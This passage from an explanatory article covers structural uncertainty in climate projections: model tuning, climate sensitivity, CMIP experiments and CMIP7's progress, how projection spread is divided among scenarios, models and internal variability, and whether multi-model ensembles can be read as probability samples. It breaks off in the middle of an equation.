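# Structural uncertainty and multi-model ensembles in climate projection

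## Climate models and the choices that make them differ

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice exchange heat, water and momentum over decades and centuries. To project future climate, scientists specify how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit, and the program calculates the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sea ice. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which sets common experiments for all of them.

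If carbon dioxide doubles and the climate has time to settle, the Canadian model CanESM5 warms by 5.64 °C, the European EC-Earth3 by 4.10 °C and the Japanese MIROC6 by 2.60 °C, according to *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation*. Differences like these reflect structural uncertainty, uncertainty about which equations, processes and approximations a model should contain. The usual way to study it is with a multi-model ensemble, a set of results from several structurally different models run under the same protocol.

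### From grid to tuned model

An Earth system model, the most complete kind of climate model, joins separate components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and increasingly for the carbon cycle. The atmosphere and ocean components each divide their fluid into a grid of cells. *Carbon system state determines warming potential of emissions* describes the low-resolution version of the Max Planck Institute's MPI-ESM1.2, which has atmospheric cells about 200 km across in 47 layers and ocean cells about 150 km across in 40 layers. The program's dynamical core solves the equations of fluid motion on this grid. It uses the winds, temperatures and pressures at one moment to compute those a short time later, and repeats this step until the end of the century. Modelling centres agree on these equations but choose different grids and numerical methods for solving them.

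Clouds are too small for a global climate model's grid to resolve. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual grid spacing as 25 to 300 km, so a whole field of clouds fits inside one cell. Modellers therefore write a parameterisation, a simplified formula that stands in for a process too small or too poorly understood to simulate directly. One formula might estimate how much of a cell is cloudy from the cell's average humidity and temperature. Another might treat all the cumulus clouds in the cell as a single plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface, and a third might use many plumes of different sizes. Turbulence, soil water and vegetation also need parameterisations.

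Each formula contains numbers that neither theory nor observation fixes precisely, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall. Tuning means adjusting these numbers to make the model match chosen observations. Developers tune in stages, and may start with a new formula in a single column of air, then move to the whole atmosphere above observed sea temperatures, and finally to the coupled system. When Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, 22 reported adjusting parameters, and 70% rated the balance between incoming and outgoing energy at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive target.

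That priority reflects how strongly small errors in the energy balance affect temperature. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, and clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre. An error of one watt per square metre, which is 5% of the cloud effect and well within the observational uncertainty, shifts a coupled model's global temperature by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Without tuning, the simulated climate would drift away from the real one even before modellers added any carbon dioxide.

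### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Climate scientists use the word forcing for an outside driver of climate change, such as greenhouse gases, volcanic dust or sunlight, which they supply to the model as input and measure in watts per square metre. A simple energy budget connects forcing to warming:

N = F + λΔT

Here F is the forcing, ΔT the warming so far, and N the rate at which the planet is still gaining heat. The feedback parameter λ is negative because a warmer planet sheds more energy to space. Warming stops when N reaches zero, at ΔT = −F/λ. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, this value of ΔT is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment gave a likely ECS range of 2.5 to 4 °C, as *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) reports.

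Because λ is in the denominator, modest changes in it can change the warming a lot. If the forcing from a doubling is 4 watts and λ is −2, about its value without any cloud feedback, the planet warms by 2 °C. If clouds thin as the planet warms and let in an extra watt of sunlight per degree, λ becomes −1 and the warming doubles to 4 °C. Another 0.4 watts per degree raises the warming to nearly 7 °C.

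The deep ocean takes many centuries to settle, so modellers rarely run a simulation to equilibrium. Instead, they abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide, run the model for 150 years, plot N against ΔT, extend the fitted line to N = 0, and halve the warming at that point to estimate ECS. A second measure, the transient climate response (TCR), is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still taking up heat when carbon dioxide reaches that level. It is 2.66 °C in CanESM5 and 1.52 °C in MIROC6.

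### One rain formula, two futures

It is hard to see the effect of a single structural choice by comparing finished models, because they differ in hundreds of ways. Zhao, Golaz and colleagues (2016) instead built three versions of one American atmosphere model that differed only in how rising cumulus clouds turn their water into rain (*Uncertainty in Model Climate Sensitivity Traced to Representations of Cumulus Precipitation Microphysics*).

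The first version uses a threshold. Rising air carries an amount q of condensed water, and everything above a limit q₀ falls out:

P = M · max(q − q₀, 0)

P is the rain and M the mass of air rising. In the other two versions only a fraction of the excess falls out in each layer of the atmosphere:

P = M · βΔp · max(q − q₀, 0)

Δp is the thickness of the layer and β is an efficiency, with βΔp never above 1. Established models use both approaches. A threshold perhaps describes a single updraft more naturally, but the formula has to represent the combined rain of a population of clouds, many of them partly ice. For such a population, Zhao and colleagues found it hard to argue that either approach is more realistic.

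They then tuned each version separately, adjusting only the rain scheme, and ran each twice, once with present-day sea temperatures and once with the sea surface 2 °C warmer everywhere.

| | Threshold | Fraction | Fraction, same efficiency in shallow and deep clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain today (mm per day) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| Low cloud cover today (%) | 37.0 | 36.3 | 34.7 |
| Net effect of clouds today (W/m²) | −24.2 | −24.7 | −24.8 |
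| Change in that effect per °C of warming (W/m²) | +0.57 | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| Sensitivity parameter (°C per W/m²) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The versions simulate similar present-day climates, generally as good as or better than those of most models in CMIP's fifth phase, but they respond very differently to warming. Warmer air condenses more water as it rises. Under the threshold rule, all of the additional water rains out, so each parcel of air leaves behind no more cloud water than before. Since fewer parcels rise in a warmer climate, low and middle-level clouds shrink and more sunlight reaches the surface. Under the fractional rule, some of the additional water stays aloft and sustains the clouds. For each watt of forcing, the threshold version warms about 1.7 times as much as the least sensitive version.

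These sensitivity figures allow a fair comparison of the versions, but they are not ECS values, because warming the sea uniformly leaves out melting sea ice and the faster warming of the poles. Zhao and colleagues looked for an observation that would clearly favour one version and had not found one.

Finer grids have not so far resolved the differences between climate models. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) points out that forty years of ever larger simulations have yet to reduce the spread in estimates of cloud feedback or climate sensitivity. It argues that any parameterisation amounts to a theory of clouds, and that the problem may lie more in these theories than in the size of the grid cells.

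### What each kind of ensemble samples

Structural uncertainty is only one source of uncertainty in climate projections, and each of the others requires its own set of model runs.

Future emissions depend on what people do, so scientists run the same model over several scenarios, from rapid cuts to continued heavy use of fossil fuels. Nobody attaches probabilities to the standard scenarios, as the University of Toronto's *Climate Model Uncertainty* explains, so each projection describes how the climate would change if emissions followed a particular path.

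Internal variability is fluctuation that the climate produces without any outside driver, such as the alternation of El Niño and La Niña in the Pacific. A tiny difference in the starting state changes the order of these fluctuations. Modellers sample them with a single-model initial-condition ensemble, which repeats one simulation many times from slightly different starting points. The Max Planck Institute has run its model 100 times over the historical period in this way. The fluctuations shift a century's global warming by only about 0.1 °C either way, but their effect on a single city is much larger.

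Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model's formulas. Modellers sample it with a perturbed-parameter ensemble, a set of runs of one model that keeps the same equations but varies many of the numbers together. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) used 100 runs that varied 34 parameters. Because 100 runs cover little of a 34-dimensional space, the team trained fast statistical substitutes for the model on those runs and searched the substitutes instead.

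Structural uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains when no choice of parameter values makes a model fit the observations, and multi-model ensembles are the tool for studying it. Yang and colleagues describe two symptoms of structural error. An observation may lie outside the range the model can produce, or the model may match one observation only by fitting another worse. These symptoms can appear even when the equations are sound, because a search can miss the parameter values that work. For example, if the data confine each of five parameters to 5% of its range, the acceptable region fills about three ten-millionths of the parameter space, and a million random samples will probably miss it.

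The distinction between structure and parameter is less firm than the terms suggest, and de Melo Viríssimo (2026), in *Is it possible to have confidence in climate information*, complains that researchers use "structural uncertainty" without defining it clearly. For example, raising β until βΔp equals 1 turns the fractional rain formula into the threshold formula for warm clouds. A researcher who varied β only within its customary range would miss this and report a much narrower spread of possible futures than the physics allows.

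Changing the value of a single parameter can also affect a model as much as a new formula. In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe how the Max Planck team corrected programming errors in its atmosphere model and found that ECS had risen from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. In the corrected model, almost all the low tropical cloud sat in the bottom kilometre of air. Warming strengthened the shallow convection that dries this layer, and the clouds dissolved. The team then increased tenfold the rate at which rising air mixes with its surroundings. Moisture now escaped higher up, so clouds also formed between one and three kilometres, and with warming, gains in cloud there offset the losses below. This change largely removed the excess sensitivity without harming other aspects of the simulation. After further adjustments, some of which involved compromises,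 the finished model had an ECS of about 2.8 °C.

### Why the past is a weak test

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and within a few years they have thousands of cases to judge their method by. A projection for 2100 can be checked only once, too late to be useful. Even that check would be difficult, because real emissions will not have followed any scenario exactly and the real climate will have had its own sequence of El Niños. Modellers therefore test their models against the past and present climate, assuming that a model that does badly there will also do badly in the future.

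The converse does not follow. Models that fit the record equally well can diverge afterwards, a problem known as equifinality. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximation for warming under a gradually rising forcing that shows how this happens:

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

where κ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. Suppose one model has λ = −1.2, κ = 0.8 and a forcing to date of 1.7 watts. It has warmed by 0.85 °C. Give a second model half the feedback, λ = −0.6, and let its aerosols (fine polluting particles that reflect sunlight) cool the planet by half a watt more, so that its total forcing is 1.19. It too has warmed by 0.85 °C. Now add 3 watts of greenhouse forcing to both and leave the aerosols alone. The first model reaches 2.4 °C and the second 3.0 °C, and their equilibrium sensitivities are about 3.3 and 6.7 °C. In the second model two errors may have cancelled for a century,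 and they stop cancelling once greenhouse gases dominate.

The amount of past warming is thus a poor way to tell models apart, though its timing is more useful. Using a simple two-layer model, Mauritsen and Roeckner estimated that their 7 °C version would have warmed about 0.5 °C too much by the present. Stronger aerosol cooling corrected the total warming but left the decades from the 1960s to the early 2000s colder than observed. Several high-sensitivity models in CMIP's sixth phase are also too cold in those decades. Mauritsen and Roeckner consider a match with the record necessary but not sufficient.

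Tuning weakens the test further, since modellers already know the observed warming. The Max Planck team openly lowered its model's sensitivity to improve the match with that warming, so the match cannot count as independent confirmation. In the 2014 poll, 35% of centres called twentieth-century warming a very important or decisive tuning target, and 30% would not consider it at all. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that even the centres in the second group can be sure they have not tuned to it, because a team may stop adjusting a sensitive parameter once the warming curve looks right. CMIP's fifth phase did not require centres to document how they had tuned their models.

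A model's fit to observations can even improve when its physics gets worse. The American model GFDL CM3 warmed too little over the twentieth century. Its developers found that they could correct this by reducing the size at which cloud droplets turn to rain, but the size required was smaller than observations support. Conversely, replacing a poor formula with a better one may worsen the overall fit, because the old error had been cancelling another that is still there.

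Such judgements also affect which models outsiders see. The 7 °C version never became a finished climate model. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that earlier CMIP ensembles contained fewer very sensitive models than one would expect from random variation in model-building. They suggest that other centres may have discarded such models too, though nobody knows how often.

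## How intercomparison projects produce an ensemble, and what its spread contains

If two modelling groups publish projections for 2100 that differ by a degree, their models may respond differently to the same emissions, or the groups may have assumed different emissions, volcanic activity or sunlight. An intercomparison project removes the differences in assumptions by having every group run the same experiments with the same inputs. The groups also publish their results in the same format.

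### From AMIP to CMIP7

According to Katzenberger and colleagues, the first systematic international comparison of climate models was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) of 1990. Groups ran only their atmosphere models, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice as input. CMIP extended the comparison to models that combine atmosphere and ocean. Its first phase contained only control runs, in which external drivers stay constant. Later phases added the historical period, future emissions and many specialised experiments.

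By the sixth phase (CMIP6), 22 endorsed projects were requesting experiments. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) report in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that modelling centres tried to finish all the experiments in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment and found the load too heavy. CMIP7 has a compulsory core and a short list of optional experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, for the next IPCC assessment. Other experiments run on their own timetables.

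The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, oversees CMIP. CMIP's scientific panel sets the compulsory runs, and research communities design the others through model intercomparison projects (MIPs). CMIP lists 42 MIPs, including ScenarioMIP, which writes the emissions scenarios.

### What a group has to run

To take part in CMIP7, a group must complete the core experiments, called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, German for "climate").

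| Run | Set-up | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AMIP | Atmosphere only, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice | Tests the atmosphere without the errors of a simulated ocean |
| Pre-industrial control | Forcings stay at about their 1850 levels | Reveals internal variability and any slow drift |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Carbon dioxide quadruples at once | Gives an estimate of ECS |
| 1% a year | Carbon dioxide rises steadily | Gives TCR |
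| Historical | Forcings follow the record from 1850 to 2021 | Allows comparison with observations |
| Three fixed-sea runs | Atmosphere only, with pre-industrial seas and different forcings | Measure how strong each forcing is in this particular model |

CMIP7 adds the historical run and the runs with fixed sea-surface temperatures to the core. CMIP also now recommends 300 years for the run with quadrupled CO2, twice the earlier length, because the shorter run gives a less reliable estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS).

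For the historical run, groups download shared files of greenhouse gas concentrations, aerosol emissions, volcanic particles, sunlight, land use and ozone. The run ends in 2021 because aerosol emission estimates for later years are less certain. In CMIP6 it ended in 2014.

The scenarios continue from there, and Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) describe seven of them in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. In the high scenario, governments roll back their climate policies. In the medium one, policies stay as they were in 2025, and in the very low one, emissions fall as far as the designers consider plausible. The other four are high-to-low, medium-to-low, low, and low-to-negative. In the low-to-negative scenario, people eventually remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. CMIP has asked groups to run the high and very low scenarios first, so that researchers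 who study regional climate, impacts and ice sheets get both ends of the range early.

That range has narrowed. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts warming in 2100 at between 1.6 and 3.3 °C across the seven new scenarios, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C for their predecessors. The upper end is lower because a century dominated by coal no longer looks plausible.

Economic models of energy and land use produce the scenario emissions, whose first years seldom match the end of the historical record. A separate team adjusts the scenario emissions so that the two join smoothly. Without this step, every climate model would receive a sudden jump in emissions where the scenario begins.

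Finally, to publish its output, the group registers its model, components and grids, converts the results to a standard format and runs them through automatic checks. The data then go to the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of archives where anyone can download them for free.

### Where CMIP7 stands at the end of 2026

Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes, which would take two and a half years to download on a fast connection. Progress has been slower than the centres planned. The *2026-02-12 update* (2026) from input4MIPs, CMIP's registry of input data, reports that in November 2025 about 14 of them intended to provide their control, historical, high and very low runs by 1 July 2026. The last inputs for the high and very low scenarios appeared only in April, and the archive was ready for CMIP7 data in early June, as CMIP (2026)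 told the modelling groups. At the start of September Hausfather described the groups as "just getting started" on the full simulations.

Some CMIP7 output has since arrived. EERIE, a European project on high-resolution ocean modelling, held a seminar on 16 November, *All things CMIP7* (2026). It presented sea temperatures and trends from simulations that were already in the archive or on their way, including some from a UK Met Office model. CLIVAR, the World Climate Research Programme's project on ocean and climate variability, has scheduled a workshop for January 2027 on the runs available by then. Its organisers hope for papers before the IPCC's deadline of 15 March. Analysing CMIP7's spread will require a much fuller archive, so the published figures on spread still come from earlier phases.

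CMIP7 will also change what the spread includes. In the past, a separate carbon-cycle model usually converted emissions into a single curve of carbon dioxide concentration that every climate model received. Many newer models can take the emissions themselves and calculate how much carbon the land and ocean absorb. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (van Vuuren et al., 2026) recommends that groups run most scenarios this way if they can, because it represents the uncertainty better. Models disagree enough about the carbon cycle that, by 2014, emissions-driven historical runs in CMIP6 had between 15 parts per million too little carbon dioxide and 20 too much. In an emissions-driven ensemble, this disagreement produces differences in temperature that a shared concentration curve would hide.

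### What the groups share and what they decide

CMIP fixes the experiments, the input files and the output format. Each modelling group chooses its own equations, grid, parameterisations and tuning. CMIP also sets no requirements for the spin-up, the long preliminary run that lets the simulated ocean and soils settle before the control run begins. A group may calculate ozone or fire emissions inside its model instead of reading them from a file. It also decides which optional experiments to do. A single historical run is enough to qualify, although CMIP strongly encourages more.

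Sharing the inputs makes the models comparable, but it also gives them the same input errors. CMIP7 has already had several. The first historical ozone file was not continuous with the pre-industrial one, and the corrected version contained about 10% more ozone. CMIP's panel advised centres that read ozone from the file to rerun their simulations if possible. In one version of the emissions files for the high and very low scenarios, all emissions from forest and grassland burning were zero.

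Users noticed the ozone problem and reported it publicly, which is an advantage of a shared file that many people read. But an error that nobody notices enters every model that uses the file. The models may still agree with one another, and comparing them will not expose the error.

The same applies to anything the inputs leave out. In the scenarios, the amount of volcanic particles returns to its 1850–2021 average within nine years and stays there, so no standard projection contains a major eruption later in the century. CMIP also wanted to supply data on meltwater from ice sheets, but could not validate a dataset in time.

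Models given identical input files can still produce different forcing, because each model has to calculate how much heat a given amount of carbon dioxide traps, and its radiation code may be inaccurate. Shiv Priyam Raghuraman of the University of Illinois found that about half the uncertainty in the models' effective forcing from carbon dioxide comes from this direct trapping of heat, before the atmosphere has adjusted, according to a summary of CMIP's March 2026 meeting in Kyoto (CMIP, 2026). The physics of the direct effect is known much more precisely than the models' spread suggests, so some of the spread comes from a calculation that modellers could check now.

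### An ensemble of opportunity

CMIP collects the models that groups have the money, staff and computers to run, rather than drawing a sample from a population of models. Researchers call the result an ensemble of opportunity. Katzenberger and colleagues note that the contributors range from long-established centres to newer groups running adapted versions of another group's model. One centre may enter several configurations of the same model, while another enters only one.

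Researchers then narrow the collection further. A study of three scenarios can use only the models that ran all three. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton selected the 15 models for the analysis described below purely by the availability of data.

CMIP considered choosing models in advance for CMIP7 but decided against it, for reasons that Dunne and colleagues explain. Nobody knows how a new model will respond until it has run, so a committee would have to judge it by the models it was built from, which can mislead. The American CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2 have very similar atmosphere components, yet their climate sensitivities were near opposite ends of the CMIP6 range. A model may also do poorly on temperature and well on rainfall, and the more measures a committee considers, the more arbitrary its ranking becomes. These are good reasons for open participation, but it also means that the number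 of models giving a certain answer partly reflects who had funding, which makes it difficult to interpret the spread as a probability.

### Dividing the spread

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, asked how much of the spread in projected temperature came from emissions, from the models and from internal variability. They used 45 projections, one from each of 15 models in CMIP's third phase under each of three scenarios.

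To separate a model's response from its random fluctuations, they fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to each projection from 1950 to 2099. For model m, scenario s and year t:

X = i + x + ε

X is the simulated temperature and i the temperature in a reference period. The smooth change since then is x, which they took as the response to forcing, and ε is the leftover wiggle, which they took as internal variability. The three parts of the spread are then variances, average squared distances from a mean:

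V = meanₘ [ varₛ,ₜ (ε) ]

M(t) = meanₛ [ varₘ (x) ]

S(t) = varₛ [ meanₘ (x) ]

T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

V, the internal variability, is the size of the fluctuations in each model, averaged over the models. M, the model uncertainty, is the spread among the models' smooth curves under each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. S, the scenario uncertainty, is the spread among the scenarios after the models have been averaged. Hawkins and Sutton also gave somewhat less weight to models that had warmed too much or too little by 2000, but this made little difference.

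They assumed that V stays constant and that the three parts add together without interacting. The second assumption is not strictly true, because models usually disagree more when emissions are higher, but an analysis of variance that includes interaction terms leads to similar conclusions.

The fitted curve is a weaker part of the method. If the Atlantic happens to be warm for thirty years in one simulation, the polynomial follows that warmth, and the method counts a chance fluctuation as part of the model's response.

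### Large ensembles in place of fitted curves

A single-model initial-condition ensemble with enough runs makes the curve unnecessary. Averaging the runs cancels most of the fluctuations and leaves the response to forcing, and the scatter around the average is the internal variability. *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, by Deser, Lehner and colleagues, describes an archive of such ensembles from seven models.

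*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) redid the division using this archive, which has 16 to 100 runs per model. M became the variance between the seven models' ensemble averages, and internal variability became the variance between runs of the same model, averaged over the seven models. This version also lets internal variability change over time. Few of the seven models had run more than one scenario, so S still came from CMIP's fifth phase.

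The archive also made it possible to test the older method. The test treated each run of a single model as if it came from a different model, then fitted the polynomials. The model part of the variance should have been zero, since there was only one model. For global temperature, it peaked at about 10% of the total variance around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For global rainfall, it peaked at about 25%. For temperature over the British Isles, the peak ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on which model supplied the runs. The polynomial method therefore works reasonably well for global temperature but can badly exaggerate disagreement between models in a small region.

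Using many models helps because some of the errors in the individual curves average out. The large ensembles come from seven models, which may not cover the range of a full CMIP phase. For the quantities that Lehner and colleagues examined, the seven represented the 28 models from the fifth phase fairly well.

### A worked example

Suppose three models each run a low and a high scenario three times. The table gives invented figures for a region's warming late in the century, in °C.

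| Model | Low scenario, three runs | Average | High scenario, three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.7 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.3, 3.6, 3.9 | 3.6 |

In each set of three runs, one is 0.3 below the set's average, one equals it and one is 0.3 above it. The internal variability, measured as a variance, is therefore (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06.

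The model part, M, is based on the variance of the model averages within each scenario. This variance is 0.06 in the low scenario and 0.24 in the high one, so M is their mean, 0.15. The scenario means are 1.5 and 3.0, each 0.75 from the midpoint, so the scenario part, S, is 0.75², or about 0.56. With internal variability included, the total is 0.77, which is also the variance of all 18 numbers. Emissions account for 73% of the total, the models for 19% and internal variability for 8%.

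Suppose each group had done only one run of the low scenario. A researcher might have received 1.5 from all three models and concluded that they agreed perfectly. Or the three numbers could have been 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1, whose variance is 0.24, four times the true disagreement in that scenario. Even three runs are few in practice, because averaging n runs leaves 1/n of the internal variance.

The shares also depend on which scenarios people chose to run. If the high scenario is lowered until its mean is 2.25 °C, and we assume for simplicity that M stays at 0.15, S drops to 0.14 and the models' share rises from 19% to 43%, even though the models are unchanged. CMIP7's narrower set of scenarios is likely to have a similar effect, so a larger model share in CMIP7 would not by itself mean that the spread between models had grown.

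### How the shares change with time and place

Lehner and colleagues confirmed the overall pattern that Hawkins and Sutton had found for global temperature averaged over decades. The largest source of uncertainty is internal variability at first, then differences between models, and from about the middle of the century the choice of scenario.

Internal variability is larger in a single region than in the global mean, because warm and cold anomalies cancel less over a smaller area. Hawkins and Sutton attributed 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions to it for the first decade of their projections. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere. They accounted for over 70% of the variance at high latitudes, where models differ in how melting ice and other feedbacks amplify warming. In the ninth decade, differences between scenarios were the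 largest source over much of the globe, but model differences were still larger at high latitudes.

These percentages differ considerably between the two phases of CMIP in Lehner and colleagues' figures. The table gives each source's share of the uncertainty in local temperature change, averaged over the globe. Internal variability's share is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Source | Phase | 2015–2024 | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
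|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | CMIP5 | 14% | 26% | 24% |
| | CMIP6 | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| Scenario | CMIP5 | 31% | 65% | 74% |
| | CMIP6 | 2% | 26% | 54% |
| Internal variability | CMIP5 | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| | CMIP6 | 58% | 9% | 1% |

For the middle of the century, the model and scenario shares of the spread are nearly reversed between CMIP5 and CMIP6. One reason is that the CMIP6 models have a wider range of climate sensitivities. The other is the scenarios' start date. The CMIP5 scenarios began after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the CMIP5 scenarios had nine more years to diverge. Each share therefore depends on the ensemble, scenarios and reference period, which should be reported with it.

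For rainfall, by contrast, the scenario remains unimportant throughout the century in most places. The models' share of local uncertainty in the fourth decade is 59% when estimated from the fitted curves, in both CMIP5 and CMIP6, but 34% when estimated from the large ensembles. Much of that gap probably arises because the curves follow chance fluctuations. Near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty in winter precipitation at the end of the century, so most of the spread would remain even if the models agreed perfectly.

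Models also disagree about how strongly the climate fluctuates. For summer rainfall over the Sahel, internal variability accounts for about 40 to 80% of the spread during the first half of the century, depending on the model. Part of the spread attributed to internal variability is therefore uncertain for the same reasons as the models' response to forcing.

### Disagreement and error

The model part is often labelled "model uncertainty", but it measures how much the models disagree. Adding 1 °C to every number in the worked example raises the averages by a degree but leaves every variance unchanged, so M would still be 0.15 if all three models ran a degree too warm. M would be zero if the three groups had made the same mistake and arrived at the same answer.

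Hawkins and Sutton noted that they had measured "spread", the variance of the predictions, and not "skill", which depends on how close predictions are to what happens. They also warned against assuming that the ensemble average is the best prediction, or even an unbiased one. *Sources of uncertainty in multi-model large ensemble projections* examines the winter North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure that steers storms towards or away from Europe, and attributes two-thirds of the spread in late-century projections to differences between models. It also warns that this estimate is biased by systematic errors in the models' response to forcing and in their internal variability.

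M also does not isolate structural uncertainty. Each model has one set of tuned parameters, so M includes differences in tuning as well as differences in equations. Separating the two would require several groups to run perturbed-parameter ensembles under the same protocol, and CMIP has no such collection.

Research on weather forecasts has found that the relation between spread and skill is rarely simple, and in 2009 very little research had examined this relation for climate. Hawkins and Sutton recommended starting more climate predictions from the observed state of the ocean, because researchers can compare such predictions directly with observations and learn how far to trust the spread.

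## Whether an ensemble can be read as a probability sample

If 16 of 20 models project more than 3 °C of warming, a natural estimate of the chance of more than 3 °C is 80%. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) traces this practice to 2001, when Jouni Räisänen and Tim Palmer estimated the probability of an event as the fraction of 17 models that simulated it.

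Other ways of combining models can give very different answers. Under a mid-range emissions scenario, counting models gives a 33% chance that Mediterranean winters will warm by more than 3 °C by the end of this century. A method that gives less weight to models with large present-day errors or outlying projections puts the chance at 1%. To choose between such figures, a researcher has to assume something about how the real climate relates to the models.

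### Two readings of the same numbers

Under the truth-centred reading, models scatter around the real climate. Write T for the real value of some quantity and mᵢ for its value in model i:

mᵢ = T + eᵢ

If the errors eᵢ are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, they partly cancel when researchers average N models, and the typical error of the average is σ/√N. With 25 models, that is a fifth of a single model's typical error, and it approaches zero as N grows. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 used an equation of this kind, in which each model's response to forcing was the real response plus that model's error.

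Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, set this against the exchangeable reading, under which the real climate is like one more draw from the distribution the models come from:

mᵢ = μ + eᵢ

T = μ + e₀

Here μ is the centre of the distribution and represents what modellers collectively believe about the climate. There is no reason to expect it to equal the truth. The error of one model is now mᵢ − T = eᵢ − e₀. Both terms have variance σ², so the typical error is σ√2. For the average of N models, the error variance is σ²/N from the models plus σ² from the real climate, so the typical error is σ√(1 + 1/N), which falls towards σ as N grows but never below it.

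The errors of any two models also have e₀ in common. Their covariance is σ² and each has variance 2σ², so they correlate at 0.5 even if the two modelling groups shared no code or ideas. A positive correlation between errors therefore does not prove copying, and researchers who measure shared ancestry between models have to allow for this baseline correlation.

The two readings give very different intervals for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, took the ECS values of 19 models from CMIP's third phase (CMIP3). If these were independent truth-centred estimates, the 95% interval for the real ECS would be 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. Under the exchangeable reading, the real ECS is like a twentieth draw and has a 2 in 20 chance of falling outside the range of the other 19, so the models' full range, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, is a 90%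 interval.

The truth-centred reading is hardly more plausible if we assume fewer independent models. With only eight, each equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight would fall on the same side of the truth once in 128 cases, so the range from 2.1 to 4.4 °C would be a 99% interval. Annan and Hargreaves consider such confidence unrealistic, given the limitations that all climate models share. The reading also implies that scientists could learn the future climate as precisely as they liked by building more models of the same quality, without better computers or any new understanding of clouds.

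The choice depends partly on the quantity being compared. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that even a perfect model would have its El Niños in different years from the real ones. In a year-by-year temperature record, perfect models would scatter around the forced warming just as the observations do, and their average would be smoother than any of them. If researchers average over a period long enough to remove these fluctuations, perfect models would all match the observations, so any remaining differences come from model errors. The scatter in CMIP ensembles comes from both fluctuations and model errors, which are difficult to separate because there is only one observed record.

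### How the error of the average levels off

The two readings imply different changes in error as more models are added to the average, and researchers can check these against today's climate. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) did this with 22 CMIP3 models in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*. They compared simulated near-surface temperatures for 1980–1999 with ERA40, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They averaged random subsets of the models, from very small ones to the full set, and measured the typical local error of each average.

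The error of the average fell considerably as the number of models rose to about five, and hardly at all after ten. It levelled off at more than half of its starting value, so about half of a typical model's error would remain even in an average of infinitely many such models. With all 22 models, the error was two to three times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent.

A general formula describes this behaviour. If one model's typical error is s and the errors of different models correlate at ρ on average, the average of N models has a typical error of

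s √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

which approaches s√ρ. The truth-centred reading has ρ = 0 and no floor. The exchangeable reading has ρ = 0.5 and a floor at 71% of s. A floor at just over half corresponds to a correlation a little above 0.25.

This result rules out the truth-centred reading for present-day temperature. The exchangeable reading fits better, though the floor it predicts is somewhat too high. One explanation is that the real climate lies nearer the middle of the ensemble than a typical model does.

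Averaging also removed large errors less effectively than small ones. Knutti and colleagues attribute this to processes that many models misrepresent in the same way, such as those that depend on mountains or coastal currents too narrow for the grid to resolve.

### Why the average beats most of its members

Study after study has found that the ensemble average matches observations better than almost any single model. This looks like support for the truth-centred reading, but it follows largely from arithmetic. If O is the observed value and M the average of the models, then for any set of numbers

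(1/N) Σ(mᵢ − O)² = (1/N) Σ(mᵢ − M)² + (M − O)²

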